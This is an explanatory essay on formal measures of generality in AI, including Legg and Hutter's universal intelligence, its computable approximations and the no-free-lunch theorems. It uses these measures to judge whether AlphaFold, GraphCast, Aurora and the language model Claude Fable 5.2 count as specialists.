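# Formal measures of generality and how they classify specialist AI systems

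## Four systems to classify and what a measure must specify

In artificial intelligence, generality is the breadth of problems a system can handle, as distinct from its skill at any one of them. A chess engine that beats every human player but does nothing else has great skill and almost no generality. A person who plays passable chess and can also cook dinner and fill in a tax return is far more general. Researchers have proposed several formal measures that express generality as a number or a ranking, and these differ considerably in what they count.

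People want the classification mainly because some laws and policy proposals treat narrow and general systems differently. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, complain that the European Union's AI Act restricts some specialised models more heavily than models claimed to be generally capable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality, autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity should shape how society governs AI agents.

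Specialist systems are AI systems built for one domain, however well they perform in it. A chess engine is too easy a case to tell a good measure from a bad one. Some specialist systems in science now do things no person can, and three of them make harder and better test cases: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the weather models GraphCast and Aurora. Claude Fable 5.2, a current general-purpose language model, serves as the comparison.

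All four systems are trained models. A model here is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly runs the function on example inputs, compares its outputs with the right answers and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, and researchers then call the model frozen. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Ideally, no developer has seen the problems in advance. A task is a kind of problem with inputs, outputs and a way of scoring, though researchers disagree about what makes two tasks distinct.

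### The four systems

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence, aligned with the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins. It predicts the 3D coordinates of every atom heavier than hydrogen and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained it on the Protein Data Bank, an archive of structures determined by experiment. They then ran the trained network on about 350,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained the same design again from scratch on both the archive and those predictions.

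Nobody predicts a protein's shape by looking at its sequence, so "superhuman" has to be judged here against something else, such as rival software or laboratory experiment. CASP, a contest held every two years, is an unusually clean test of software because entrants predict structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet released. At the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Laboratory experiment is a harder standard to meet, and Jumper and colleagues claim only that AlphaFold is competitive with it in a majority of cases. AlphaFold's advantage over the laboratory is speed. One experimental structure can take months or years, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) notes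 that decades of such work had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, forecasts the weather for the whole globe. It takes two snapshots of the atmosphere, the current one and one from six hours earlier, and predicts the snapshot six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back in as input extends the forecast to ten days. Each snapshot covers a grid of about a million points spaced a quarter of a degree apart, with 227 values at every point, including temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. The model has 36.7 million parameters. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022, *GraphCast*) trained it on the years 1979 to 2017 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid, and kept 2018 onwards for testing.

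Here too, no forecaster could fill in a grid like that unaided, so GraphCast is compared with another system. This is HRES, the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. Lam and colleagues describe it as the best operational system of its type. GraphCast had the smaller error on about 90% of the forecast targets they compared, and it takes under a minute on a single specialised chip, while HRES takes around an hour. So "superhuman" for a weather model means better than the leading physics-based forecast, which experts developed over decades.

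Aurora, from Microsoft Research, forecasts the weather as GraphCast does, and also handles several related tasks. It takes in the recent state of the atmosphere or the sea surface and predicts the next state, and it can work with different sets of variables at different resolutions. Its developers trained it in two phases. Pretraining is the long, compute-heavy phase on a large, varied body of data. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining Aurora, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to predict six hours ahead. This took about two and a half weeks on 32 processors and used over a million hours of forecasts, reconstructions and climate simulations, most of it atmospheric. Fine-tuning is further training on data for a new task, and it usually needs much less data and computing. The developers fine-tuned Aurora separately for air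 pollution, ocean waves, tropical cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather, and in each case it beat the established forecasting systems on most targets.

The cyclone result is the closest in this group to a contest with humans. Teams of forecasters produce the official cyclone tracks by weighing the output of many models, and Bodnar and colleagues report that a single run of Aurora was more accurate than the official tracks of the agencies they compared. The name "Aurora" covers both a pretrained model and the models fine-tuned from it. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI weather models during the South Asian monsoon, used only the quarter-degree weather version, for consistency with the other models. It mentions the fine-tuning for air quality, ocean waves and hurricanes, but its scores for Aurora cover only weather forecasting.

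Claude Fable 5.2, a large language model that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, takes in text and images and produces text. Developers pretrain such models to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in very large collections of text, then train them further to follow instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets and synthetic data. That is vaguer than "the Protein Data Bank", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference in the training summary for Claude Fable 5.2.

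The evidence that Fable 5.2 is superhuman is more uneven than the evidence for the other three systems. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check each step. These are Anthropic's own reports of its best results. Anthropic's figures, collected in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), also show Fable 5.2 scoring 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and coming slightly behind a Google model on AutomationBench. Fable 5.2 is a reasonable choice of frontier model because it ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score for language models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings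 as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eight days later and is described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, would probably serve just as well, since the two language models differ much less from each other than either does from AlphaFold.

### The five choices

Suppose someone wants a single number for how general a system *A* is. The simplest recipe is a weighted average of its scores:

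$$G(A) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(A, r)$$

Here *i* runs over a list of tasks, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of task *i* (the weights add up to 1), *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score on that task, and *r* stands for the resources the system may use. Not every proposed measure is an average, but each one must specify which tasks to include (*i*), how to weight them (*w<sub>i</sub>*), how to score them (*s<sub>i</sub>*), what learning or resources to allow (*r*), and what exactly the system *A* is.

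If AlphaFold scores 1 on protein structure prediction and 0 on nine office tasks, its weighted average is 0.1 with equal weights, 0.5 if the protein task carries half the total weight, and 0 if the list omits that task. AlphaFold is the same in all three cases, so the differences come only from the choice and weighting of tasks. Researchers call the full set of weights the task distribution. Even when a measure's task distribution is unstated, there usually is one, since an unweighted average over a benchmark gives every item the same weight.

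Tasks are scored in different units. CASP reports ångströms, weather forecasters report the average error in temperature or pressure, and exams report the percentage of right answers. To average these scores, a measure must put them on a common scale, which means specifying what counts as zero and whether there is a ceiling. Without a ceiling, one task can dominate the average. Bodnar and colleagues estimate that Aurora produces an air-pollution forecast roughly 50,000 times faster than the physics-based system it competes with. If the score were speed relative to the existing system for each task, and Aurora scored 50,000 on one task out of ten and zero on the others, it would average 5,000, while a system that matched the existing ones on all ten tasks would average 1.

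Even a sensible error measure can favour one kind of system. Average forecast error is lower for a model that hedges by smoothing its predictions, and GraphCast's forecasts get blurrier at longer range. Lam and colleagues tested whether this explained GraphCast's lead over HRES by fitting the best possible blur to both. GraphCast stayed ahead on 88% of targets, so blurring mostly didn't explain its lead.

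A measure must also specify what a system may use to reach its score, including further training, examples in the prompt, time and computing power. Pretrained Aurora cannot forecast ocean waves until someone fine-tunes it on wave data, so it fails at wave forecasting if the rules forbid further training and does well if they allow a modest amount. A user can put worked examples into a language model's prompt, and the model can often pick up the pattern with no change to its parameters. A rule such as "no training on the test task" therefore affects the two kinds of system differently unless it also covers examples in the prompt.

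Lastly, a measure must specify whether *A* is the frozen model, the procedure that trained it, or the model with tools attached, because these can score very differently. The frozen GraphCast model forecasts weather. When Lam and colleagues added a separate program that looks for storms in its output, the combination could forecast cyclone tracks, for which they never specifically trained GraphCast. GraphCast's training procedure may be broader still, because similar networks had already learned to simulate fluids and other physical systems. AlphaFold's procedure looks much more specialised, because Jumper and colleagues built geometric facts about proteins into the network, such as the constraint that the distances between any three amino acids must be consistent with each other.

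Fable 5.2 has a similar problem. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has fewer and is available only to approved organisations. Counting the tasks each will perform would probably make Mythos the more general of the two, although their trained parameters are the same. When Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile particular systems, they specify the configuration, describing ChatGPT-3.5 as a stand-alone chat model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "with tool use".

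### Two requirements

A useful measure for classifying specialists should separate high skill in one domain from breadth, and it should not change much when AlphaFold gets better at proteins. The simple average fails the first requirement. AlphaFold, with a score of 1 on one task out of ten and 0 on the rest, averages 0.1. A weak system that scores 0.1 on all ten tasks has the same average, even though it is broad and AlphaFold is as narrow as a system can be.

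The measure should also be computable for systems that cannot read instructions. Most benchmarks for comparing language models consist of written questions, which AlphaFold cannot process because it takes amino-acid sequences as input. An evaluator could give it zero on every such question, but the score would then partly reflect its input format. Skipping the questions is worse, because AlphaFold's average would then cover only the task it was built for and come out near perfect. The evaluator could also build an adapter that translates between the questions and the model, but the score would then measure AlphaFold and the adapter together.

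The mismatch also runs in the other direction. Fable 5.2 can accept a protein sequence as text, but a single GraphCast snapshot contains 235,680,480 values, and Fable 5.2 can write at most 128,000 tokens per response, according to TecAdmin. Even at one token per value, the snapshot would be about 1,800 times too long. If Fable 5.2 were allowed to write and run code, it could get around the limit, most easily by running GraphCast, but the measure would then need a rule for which system to credit with the forecast.

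## Universal intelligence: performance weighted over all computable environments

Any measure built on a list of tasks is open to dispute over what belongs on the list. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid this problem by including every task that a computer could set. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, reduced them to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as an equation. They offer the equation as a definition of machine intelligence, but it also measures generality because it adds up success across environments.

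### Action, observation and reward

The set-up comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from a numerical reward. An environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, the environment responds with a new observation and reward, and so on indefinitely.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. In each round the player guesses whether two tossed coins will show zero, one or two heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the coins as they land are the observation, and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. With biased coins, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

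The measure includes a reward because an evaluator can't assume that a machine understands instructions. Animal researchers have the same problem and use food as the reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the subject then has to work out what the task is as well as do it, so a low score could mean failure at either.

Formally, an agent (written *π*) is any rule that takes the whole history of the interaction and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment (written *μ*) is a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. Neither definition specifies how the rule works internally, so a human pushing buttons and an algorithm that prints the digits of √e both count as agents.

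Legg and Hutter score an agent in one environment by adding up its rewards, but when the interaction never ends, which agent is ahead can depend on when the totals are compared. If one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round, the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer is ahead after 1,000. The usual fix is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but the choice of rate would affect which agent scores higher, and Legg and Hutter wanted a definition with no adjustable settings. They therefore include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and each environment's reward schedule determines how much early and late success count. The agent's value in that environment is its expected total reward, a number between 0 and 1.

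### The weight and the sum

The set *E* contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program could simulate. Because the set is infinite, its environments can't all have the same positive weight, so Legg and Hutter had to decide which should count for more.

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. If a test shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and then gives 58, but few people would call 58 the intelligent answer. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that favour simple explanations to score higher on average, and the extra weight on simple environments achieves that.

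Their yardstick for simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will do. The complexity of an environment is, in effect, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. The full measure is:

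$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here Υ(*π*) is the universal intelligence of agent *π*, the sum runs over every environment *μ* in the set *E*, *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and *V* is the agent's value in that environment. This is nearly the weighted average from the previous section, with environments as the tasks and 2<sup>−*K*</sup> as the weights. The weights don't add up to exactly 1, but their total is finite. They also depend on the reference machine, the universal computer used to measure program lengths, and changing it can change how the agents rank.

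The formula doesn't limit the agent's resources. Legg and Hutter think that including such limits in a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". An agent that looked up its answers in an impossibly large table would get full credit for them.

An environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest description, not on how hard it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter's example is an environment with high complexity that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

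### How the example agents rank

No program can calculate *K* in general, so nobody can compute Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter instead use arguments to rank some hypothetical and real agents.

A random agent scores lowest, at least among agents that aren't trying to fail. Its score is still above zero because some environments give reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, as their example of a specialised agent. Its value is very high in the environment that encodes chess, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue's value is low everywhere else because it only plays chess. They conclude that its universal intelligence is very low.

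Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple learning program. The program keeps a table of the average reward each action has earned after each observation. It chooses the action with the highest average 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it learns basic regularities in a huge number of environments, which Deep Blue does not.

Slightly better learners rank even higher. One environment gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The table program doesn't learn this because it doesn't keep track of its last action, but a version with a two-round memory learns it easily. Another environment resembles a playground slide, where climbing gives no immediate reward but leads to a larger reward on the next turn than resting does. To do well there, a program has to add up its expected rewards over two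 turns.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score by construction. It considers every environment consistent with its history so far, weights each by 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it exactly.

Legg and Hutter aren't sure how well humans would score. They think people should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as well.

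### A toy sum

The gap between Deep Blue and the table program is enormous. In an example with only two environments, one with a complexity of 5 bits and the other 200 bits, a specialist plays the 200-bit environment perfectly but scores 0.5 in the 5-bit one, the same as a random agent. A weak learner fails completely in the 200-bit environment but scores 0.6 in the 5-bit one.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Weak learner's reward |
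|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 200 bits | 6 × 10<sup>−61</sup> | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.015625 | 0.01875 |

Perfect play in the complex environment adds about 6 × 10<sup>−61</sup> to the specialist's total. Raising the reward from 0.5 to 0.6 in the simple environment adds about 0.003. The specialist would need to master roughly 5 × 10<sup>57</sup> separate 200-bit environments to match that gain.

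### AlphaFold and GraphCast as agents

AlphaFold and GraphCast count as agents under the formal definition, which covers any rule that turns histories into actions. They don't look like agents, since AlphaFold returns a structure, GraphCast returns a forecast, and neither receives a reward or acts to get one. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, considers an even odder candidate, an actual weather system. He says someone could possibly contrive an agent whose actions derive from a storm's behaviour, but he would expect it to compare badly with any decent general AI.

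To score AlphaFold on this measure, an evaluator would have to write an adapter between it and each environment. This is easy for an environment that rewards the analysis of protein folding, which Alexander notes can be constructed. The observation could contain the amino acid sequence, the action could contain AlphaFold's coordinates, and the reward could rise with accuracy. In environments unrelated to proteins, the adapter would have to do something like turn coin tosses into an amino acid sequence and then turn the predicted structure into a guess about the next toss.

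Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, treat this as a general problem. They want the task to stay the same for every subject while the interface changes, and they suggest that a fair interface should neither add nor hide information about the task. One way to formalise this is to require a one-to-one recoding, but that still leaves a vast number of possible recodings, and the score can depend on which one the evaluator picks. For example, GraphCast's six-hour forecast usually looks a lot like its input, so some adapter might let it do well in an environment that rewards copying the last observation, while another would make it fail there.

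Dowe and Hernández-Orallo make a test more universal by taking the subject's best result over many configurations. This makes sense for an animal or a person who can't respond through the standard channel. With a fixed function like GraphCast, however, the best result may come from an adapter that solves the task by itself. They do note that the recoding takes computation and needs further constraints.

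If the evaluator uses a plain adapter and doesn't search for one that happens to score well, AlphaFold behaves outside its own domain like a fixed rule that doesn't adapt to reward, and it probably earns about as much as a random agent. The rest of its score comes from folding and depends on the length of the shortest program that can generate the folding environment. A program that stored sequences and their measured structures would be many millions of bits long.

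A defender of AlphaFold could object that proteins fold according to the laws of physics, which have a short description. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a program that simulated every atom from first principles would count as short even if it took longer than the age of the universe to finish. This is a good objection, and it could plausibly cut the estimate from millions of bits to thousands.

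It doesn't change the result, though. Even a hundred characters of ordinary program code take up several hundred bits. If the program for the folding environment took only 200, which is very generous, perfect folding would add the same 6 × 10<sup>−61</sup> as in the toy sum. AlphaFold would also succeed in many variations on that environment, with different proteins or scoring rules, but if their programs all begin with the same 200 bits, their combined weight can't exceed 2<sup>−200</sup>, because no complete program in this scheme can be the beginning of another.

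The laws of physics also don't include everything these systems need. AlphaFold's input includes the sequences of related proteins, which evolved on Earth, so the program would have to contain those sequences or simulate the evolution that produced them. GraphCast learned Earth's weather, which depends on the planet's particular coastlines and mountains. A short program could simulate an atmosphere, but GraphCast would probably forecast it badly.

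To make their measure computable, Legg and Hutter propose replacing *K* with a complexity measure that counts running time as well as program length, such as Levin's *Kt*, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length. This would weaken the physics argument further, because under *Kt* a simulation that took 10<sup>30</sup> steps would have about 100 bits added to its complexity.

### A single sum hides breadth

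AlphaFold's low score doesn't establish that it is narrow. The formula shares the weakness of the simple average in the previous section, because a narrow strong agent and a broad weak one can have the same total. For example, an agent that earns all the available reward in one 3-bit environment and none elsewhere scores 0.125. An agent that earns half the available reward in that environment and in eight 6-bit ones, and none elsewhere, also scores 0.125.

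Weighting by simplicity can put the narrower system ahead. An agent that masters only the 3-bit environment scores about 130 times as much as one that masters only a thousand different 20-bit environments, though most people would call the second agent far more general. A system that could do ten thousand complicated professional jobs but was hopeless at tiny abstract games would score close to the bottom, near AlphaFold.

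Alexander makes a broader version of this complaint. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance on the rest almost completely determines its score. The general point holds because the weights add up to a finite total, so some finite set of environments carries 99.9% of it and infinitely many others share the remainder. The 100-bit cutoff is less certain. Any single 100-bit environment has a negligible weight, but there can be an enormous number of them, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the complex environments have negligible weight as a group.

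Alexander's own proposal compares agents by election. Each environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. Because there are infinitely many voters, he needs a device from mathematical logic called a free ultrafilter to decide which blocs of voters win. Under this rule no finite set of environments can swing the result, so the few simplest environments no longer dominate the comparison. AlphaFold doesn't benefit, because the folding environment has only one vote. The proposal is also unusable in practice, because mathematicians have proved both that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can exhibit one. Alexander describes his comparisons as purely theoretical.

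He does have a good argument against going to the opposite extreme and testing agents in one demanding environment. For any agent and any single environment, there is another agent that ignores everything it observes, replays the same actions and earns the same reward. (His proof assumes that agents and environments are deterministic.)

### Versions that a computer can run

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out to turn Legg and Hutter's definition into a test for people, animals and machines. They call it an anytime test because an evaluator can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They require environments that distinguish between subjects, react immediately and are balanced in their expected score. They also replace *K* with a computable measure of complexity and give complex environments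 more weight than Legg and Hutter do.

The test starts with very simple environments, then adjusts their complexity and the speed of interaction to the subject's performance. The final score reflects the complexity and speed the subject reaches. AlphaFold would presumably fail the first few environments, so the test would never reach anything as complicated as a protein. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that an evaluator can also restrict the test to one class of environments to measure a specialised ability. AlphaFold would do very well on a class built around protein folding, but that score would not measure its breadth.

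The first prototype was simpler than the original proposal and not adaptive. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) stresses that a test has to adapt to the subject's level to give stable results, which a fixed set of exercises can't do. The prototype gave humans and a few standard learning algorithms the same exercises through different interfaces, and humans didn't clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo offer several explanations, including low-complexity patterns and a limited class of environments, and conclude that the prototype doesn't measure intelligence properly. I think that is right, but the result should also make people cautious about the measure itself, because a test derived from it failed to separate humans, the standard example of general intelligence, from small programs.

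Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stay closer to the original formula. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) estimates the infinite sum by sampling. They generate random programs, treat each one as an environment, run the agent in it and average the rewards:

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

Here *N* is the number of sampled programs, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th program, and the hatted *V* is the total reward the agent earned in one run of it. The factor 2<sup>−*K*</sup> is no longer needed because the sampling already favors short programs, with each extra bit halving a program's chance of being drawn.

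The programs are in BF, a language with eight commands such as "move right", "add one" and "start loop". Legg and Veness added a command that writes a random symbol. In each round, the test places the agent's recent actions on the program's input tape and runs the program. The first output symbol becomes the reward, from −100 to +100, and the next becomes the observation. Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so Legg and Veness discard any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also discard programs that lack instructions to read input or write output.

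Legg and Veness tested a random agent, a program that tracks only the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard learning algorithm), and MC-AIXI, a runnable approximation of AIXI. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked in the order the researchers had expected, from the random agent, which scored zero, to MC-AIXI, which scored highest. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its complex model learns slowly, while the other agents kept their order. Small changes to the set-up, such as using a different number of symbols, made little difference.

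This is decent evidence that the approximation behaves sensibly for reinforcement learners, but weaker evidence about anything else, because the programs tested were all small and of a similar kind, and Legg and Veness tried only one basic reference machine.

Their sample also gives some idea of how far Alexander's complaint applies. Almost 40% of the sampled programs had 10 symbols or fewer, but a significant share had at least 20 symbols (roughly 60 bits). Complex environments together therefore keep a significant share of the weight, at least in BF. Legg and Veness found many of the 30-symbol programs incomprehensible, so these environments may be complex without resembling any task that people care about.

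AlphaFold's expected AIQ is exactly zero, however well it predicts protein structures, unless the adapter feeds the rewards into its input. The first bit of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of every reward, and Legg and Veness set that bit at random so that a random agent would score zero. Any agent that ignores its rewards also has an expected score of zero. For every environment that rewards AlphaFold for a correct structure, an equally likely environment penalises the same structure by the same amount. AlphaFold returns that structure in both, so the two results cancel.

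*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) develops the theory behind this kind of cancellation. It shows that certain symmetries in Kolmogorov complexity produce a matching symmetry in the Legg–Hutter score. If turning every reward into an equal punishment leaves each environment's complexity unchanged, an agent that ignores rewards scores zero.

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), also estimate the sum by sampling, but they use a complexity measure that penalises environments needing heavy computation, and they include the agent's use of resources in its score. GraphCast's speed would count in its favour under this rule, but only in environments where it earns some reward.

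### Verdict on the four systems

AlphaFold scores near the bottom, about level with a random agent. On generous assumptions, its advantage over a random agent is at most around 10<sup>−60</sup> in the original formula, and it has no advantage in AIQ. Better protein predictions would change its score by an amount too small to measure, so universal intelligence at least meets the requirement that a specialist shouldn't look more general as it gets better at its speciality.

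The same classification applies to GraphCast and Aurora, for the same reasons. Aurora also handles air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks, but each of these environments takes at least 200 bits to describe, so they add too little to its score to reflect that it is broader than GraphCast. Fine-tuning only adds more terms of the same negligible size.

These verdicts apply to the frozen models. An evaluator could instead test a program that trains a network like GraphCast's on whatever observations and rewards it receives, then uses the network's predictions to choose actions. That program would be a general learner and might score quite well, though much of its score would be due to the part added to choose actions.

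Claude Fable 5.2 almost certainly scores above the other three, because an adapter can write the observations and rewards as text, and a language model can pick up patterns like "alternate your actions" from its prompt. The size of its lead is much less clear without running the test. Matching Legg and Veness's longest version would take a billion actions, each of which has to wait for the environment's reply. A shorter test is feasible, but it would leave little time to learn, so the result might depend more on how quickly Fable 5.2 recognises tiny BF programs than on the range of work it can do. A small Q-learning program might beat it, as small programs did about as well as humans in the prototype.

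## No-free-lunch theorems and the choice of task distribution

Universal intelligence ranks AlphaFold near the bottom because the measure gives more weight to environments with short programs. The obvious way to remove that preference is to weight every possible problem equally, but the no-free-lunch theorems prove that every method then gets the same average score. People often cite these theorems to argue that general-purpose algorithms can't exist.

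### Why every method ties

The theorem for supervised learning, which David Wolpert published in 1996, concerns programs that learn from labelled examples. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version. There is a finite set of inputs and a finite set *Y* of labels, and a problem is any rule that gives each input one label. The learner sees the right labels for some inputs and guesses the rest. Its loss is the share of those guesses that are wrong. If every possible rule is equally likely, the expected loss of any learner *A*, whichever inputs it trains on, is:

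$$L_A = \frac{|Y| - 1}{|Y|}$$

Every learner is wrong half the time with two labels and 90% of the time with ten, the same as random guessing.

Suppose there are four inputs with binary labels, and a learner sees the first three labels and guesses the fourth. Of the 16 possible labellings, exactly two fit any three labels the learner sees, one with a 0 in the fourth place and one with a 1. Any guess is right for one and wrong for the other, so every learner is right on 8 of the 16. After seeing 1, 1, 1, a learner that guesses 1 does no better than a learner that guesses 0.

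*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a counting version of the theorem, in which learners have not only the same average error but also the same number of situations at each level of error. For example, if there are four binary labels and the learner sees only the first two, it gets both of the others right in 4 labellings, one right in 8 and neither right in 4, whatever its method.

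Wolpert and William Macready published the counterpart for optimisation in 1997. An optimiser searches for the input with the best value and learns each value only by trying the input. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of looking for the mix of chemicals that maximises a patient's chance of recovery. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many inputs and values, that the optimiser never tries the same input twice, and that its score depends only on the sequence of values it finds, not on computing time. Every optimiser then has the same average score over all possible functions from inputs to values.

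In the four-input case, any method searching for a 1 finds it on the first try in 8 of the 16 labellings, on the second in 4, on the third in 2 and on the fourth in 1. The remaining labelling has no 1. A program that moves towards higher values does no better on average than one that moves towards lower values.

Wolpert (2020) says in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorems are not an argument for weighting all problems equally. He uses the uniform average to prove results about other distributions. He considers it more important that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it meets. If a method beats random search on some functions, it must lose by the same total amount on the rest.

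Wolpert's best example is about choosing between learning algorithms. Scientists usually use cross-validation, in which they hold back some data, test each candidate on it and keep the one with the lowest error. They could instead keep the one with the highest error. Without some assumption about which problems are likely, no theorem shows that the first rule works better than the second. Wolpert adds that the same assumption justifies contests with hidden test data. CASP is such a contest, so even the claim that AlphaFold will do well on next year's proteins rests on an assumption about the task distribution, although hardly anyone would dispute that assumption.

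### Free lunches from unequal weights

A simple reply to these theorems is that not all problems are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter note that, under the uniform assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even if people had seen a blue sky every day for 1,000 years. A uniform distribution puts nearly all its probability on functions with no pattern. With 1,000 binary-labelled inputs, for instance, fewer than one labelling in a million has a description shorter than 980 bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than labellings.

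In the four-input case, a modest change in the weights breaks the tie. If the two constant labellings, 0000 and 1111, have weight 3 each and the other 14 have weight 1 each, then after three equal labels, guessing the same label again is right 75% of the time, because the labelling that continues the pattern has weight 3 and the one that breaks it has weight 1. Three equal labels come up 40% of the time (8 of the total weight of 20), and otherwise the fourth label is still a coin flip. A learner that expects patterns to continue is therefore right 60% of the time overall, and one that expects them to break is right 40% of the time, a difference known as a free lunch.

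Lattimore and Hutter note that some non-uniform distributions still leave every algorithm tied. For example, if 0000 and 0001 had weight 3 and everything else had weight 1, the fourth label would remain a coin flip whatever the first three were. Wolpert also proves, for search, that averaging over all possible distributions brings back the tie. So to favour a particular method, one has to say how the real world is non-uniform, not just that it is.

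The kind of task also matters, because the weights that helped the learner don't help an optimiser. Everitt and colleagues report a result by Igel and Toussaint that all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if functions that contain the same values equally often have equal weights. The labelling 0000 is the only one with four 0s, so tripling its weight still satisfies this condition. Because these weights treat the four inputs as interchangeable, the optimiser's observations give it no reason to try one remaining input before another.

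Both groups argue for replacing equal weights with simplicity weights similar to those in universal intelligence. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this gives a free lunch in supervised learning, using a larger version of the four-input case. The inputs are all the strings of *n* bits, and the learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of them. If every label it sees is 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. Otherwise, it uses a fallback that is wrong at most half the time. The rule "always 1" has a short program, so its weight stays above some fixed amount however large *n* gets. Any other rule that fits the data must specify which unseen inputs break the pattern, and the weight of such rules shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The learner's total expected loss is therefore below a half.

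Lattimore and Hutter themselves call this result "extremely weak". It shows only that the loss is below a half, not how far below, and the learner has already seen almost everything. They also describe another learner, which picks the simplest rule that fits its data. It does well on structured problems if its training examples are good. For example, suppose the inputs are the 16 four-bit strings and the right label is the first bit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule is probably "always 0", which gets the other eight wrong. Choosing the training examples at random mostly solves this problem. As with AIXI, no computer can run this learner exactly.

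Everitt and colleagues prove that there is a free lunch for search under simplicity weights, but also that, under weak assumptions, no computable optimiser does much better than random search. A likely reason is that simple functions can be hard to search. For example, a function that is 0 at all but one of a million inputs gives no clue to where its peak is. Specifying the peak's location takes about 20 bits on top of a short program, and there are a million such functions, so together they keep a fixed share of the weight.

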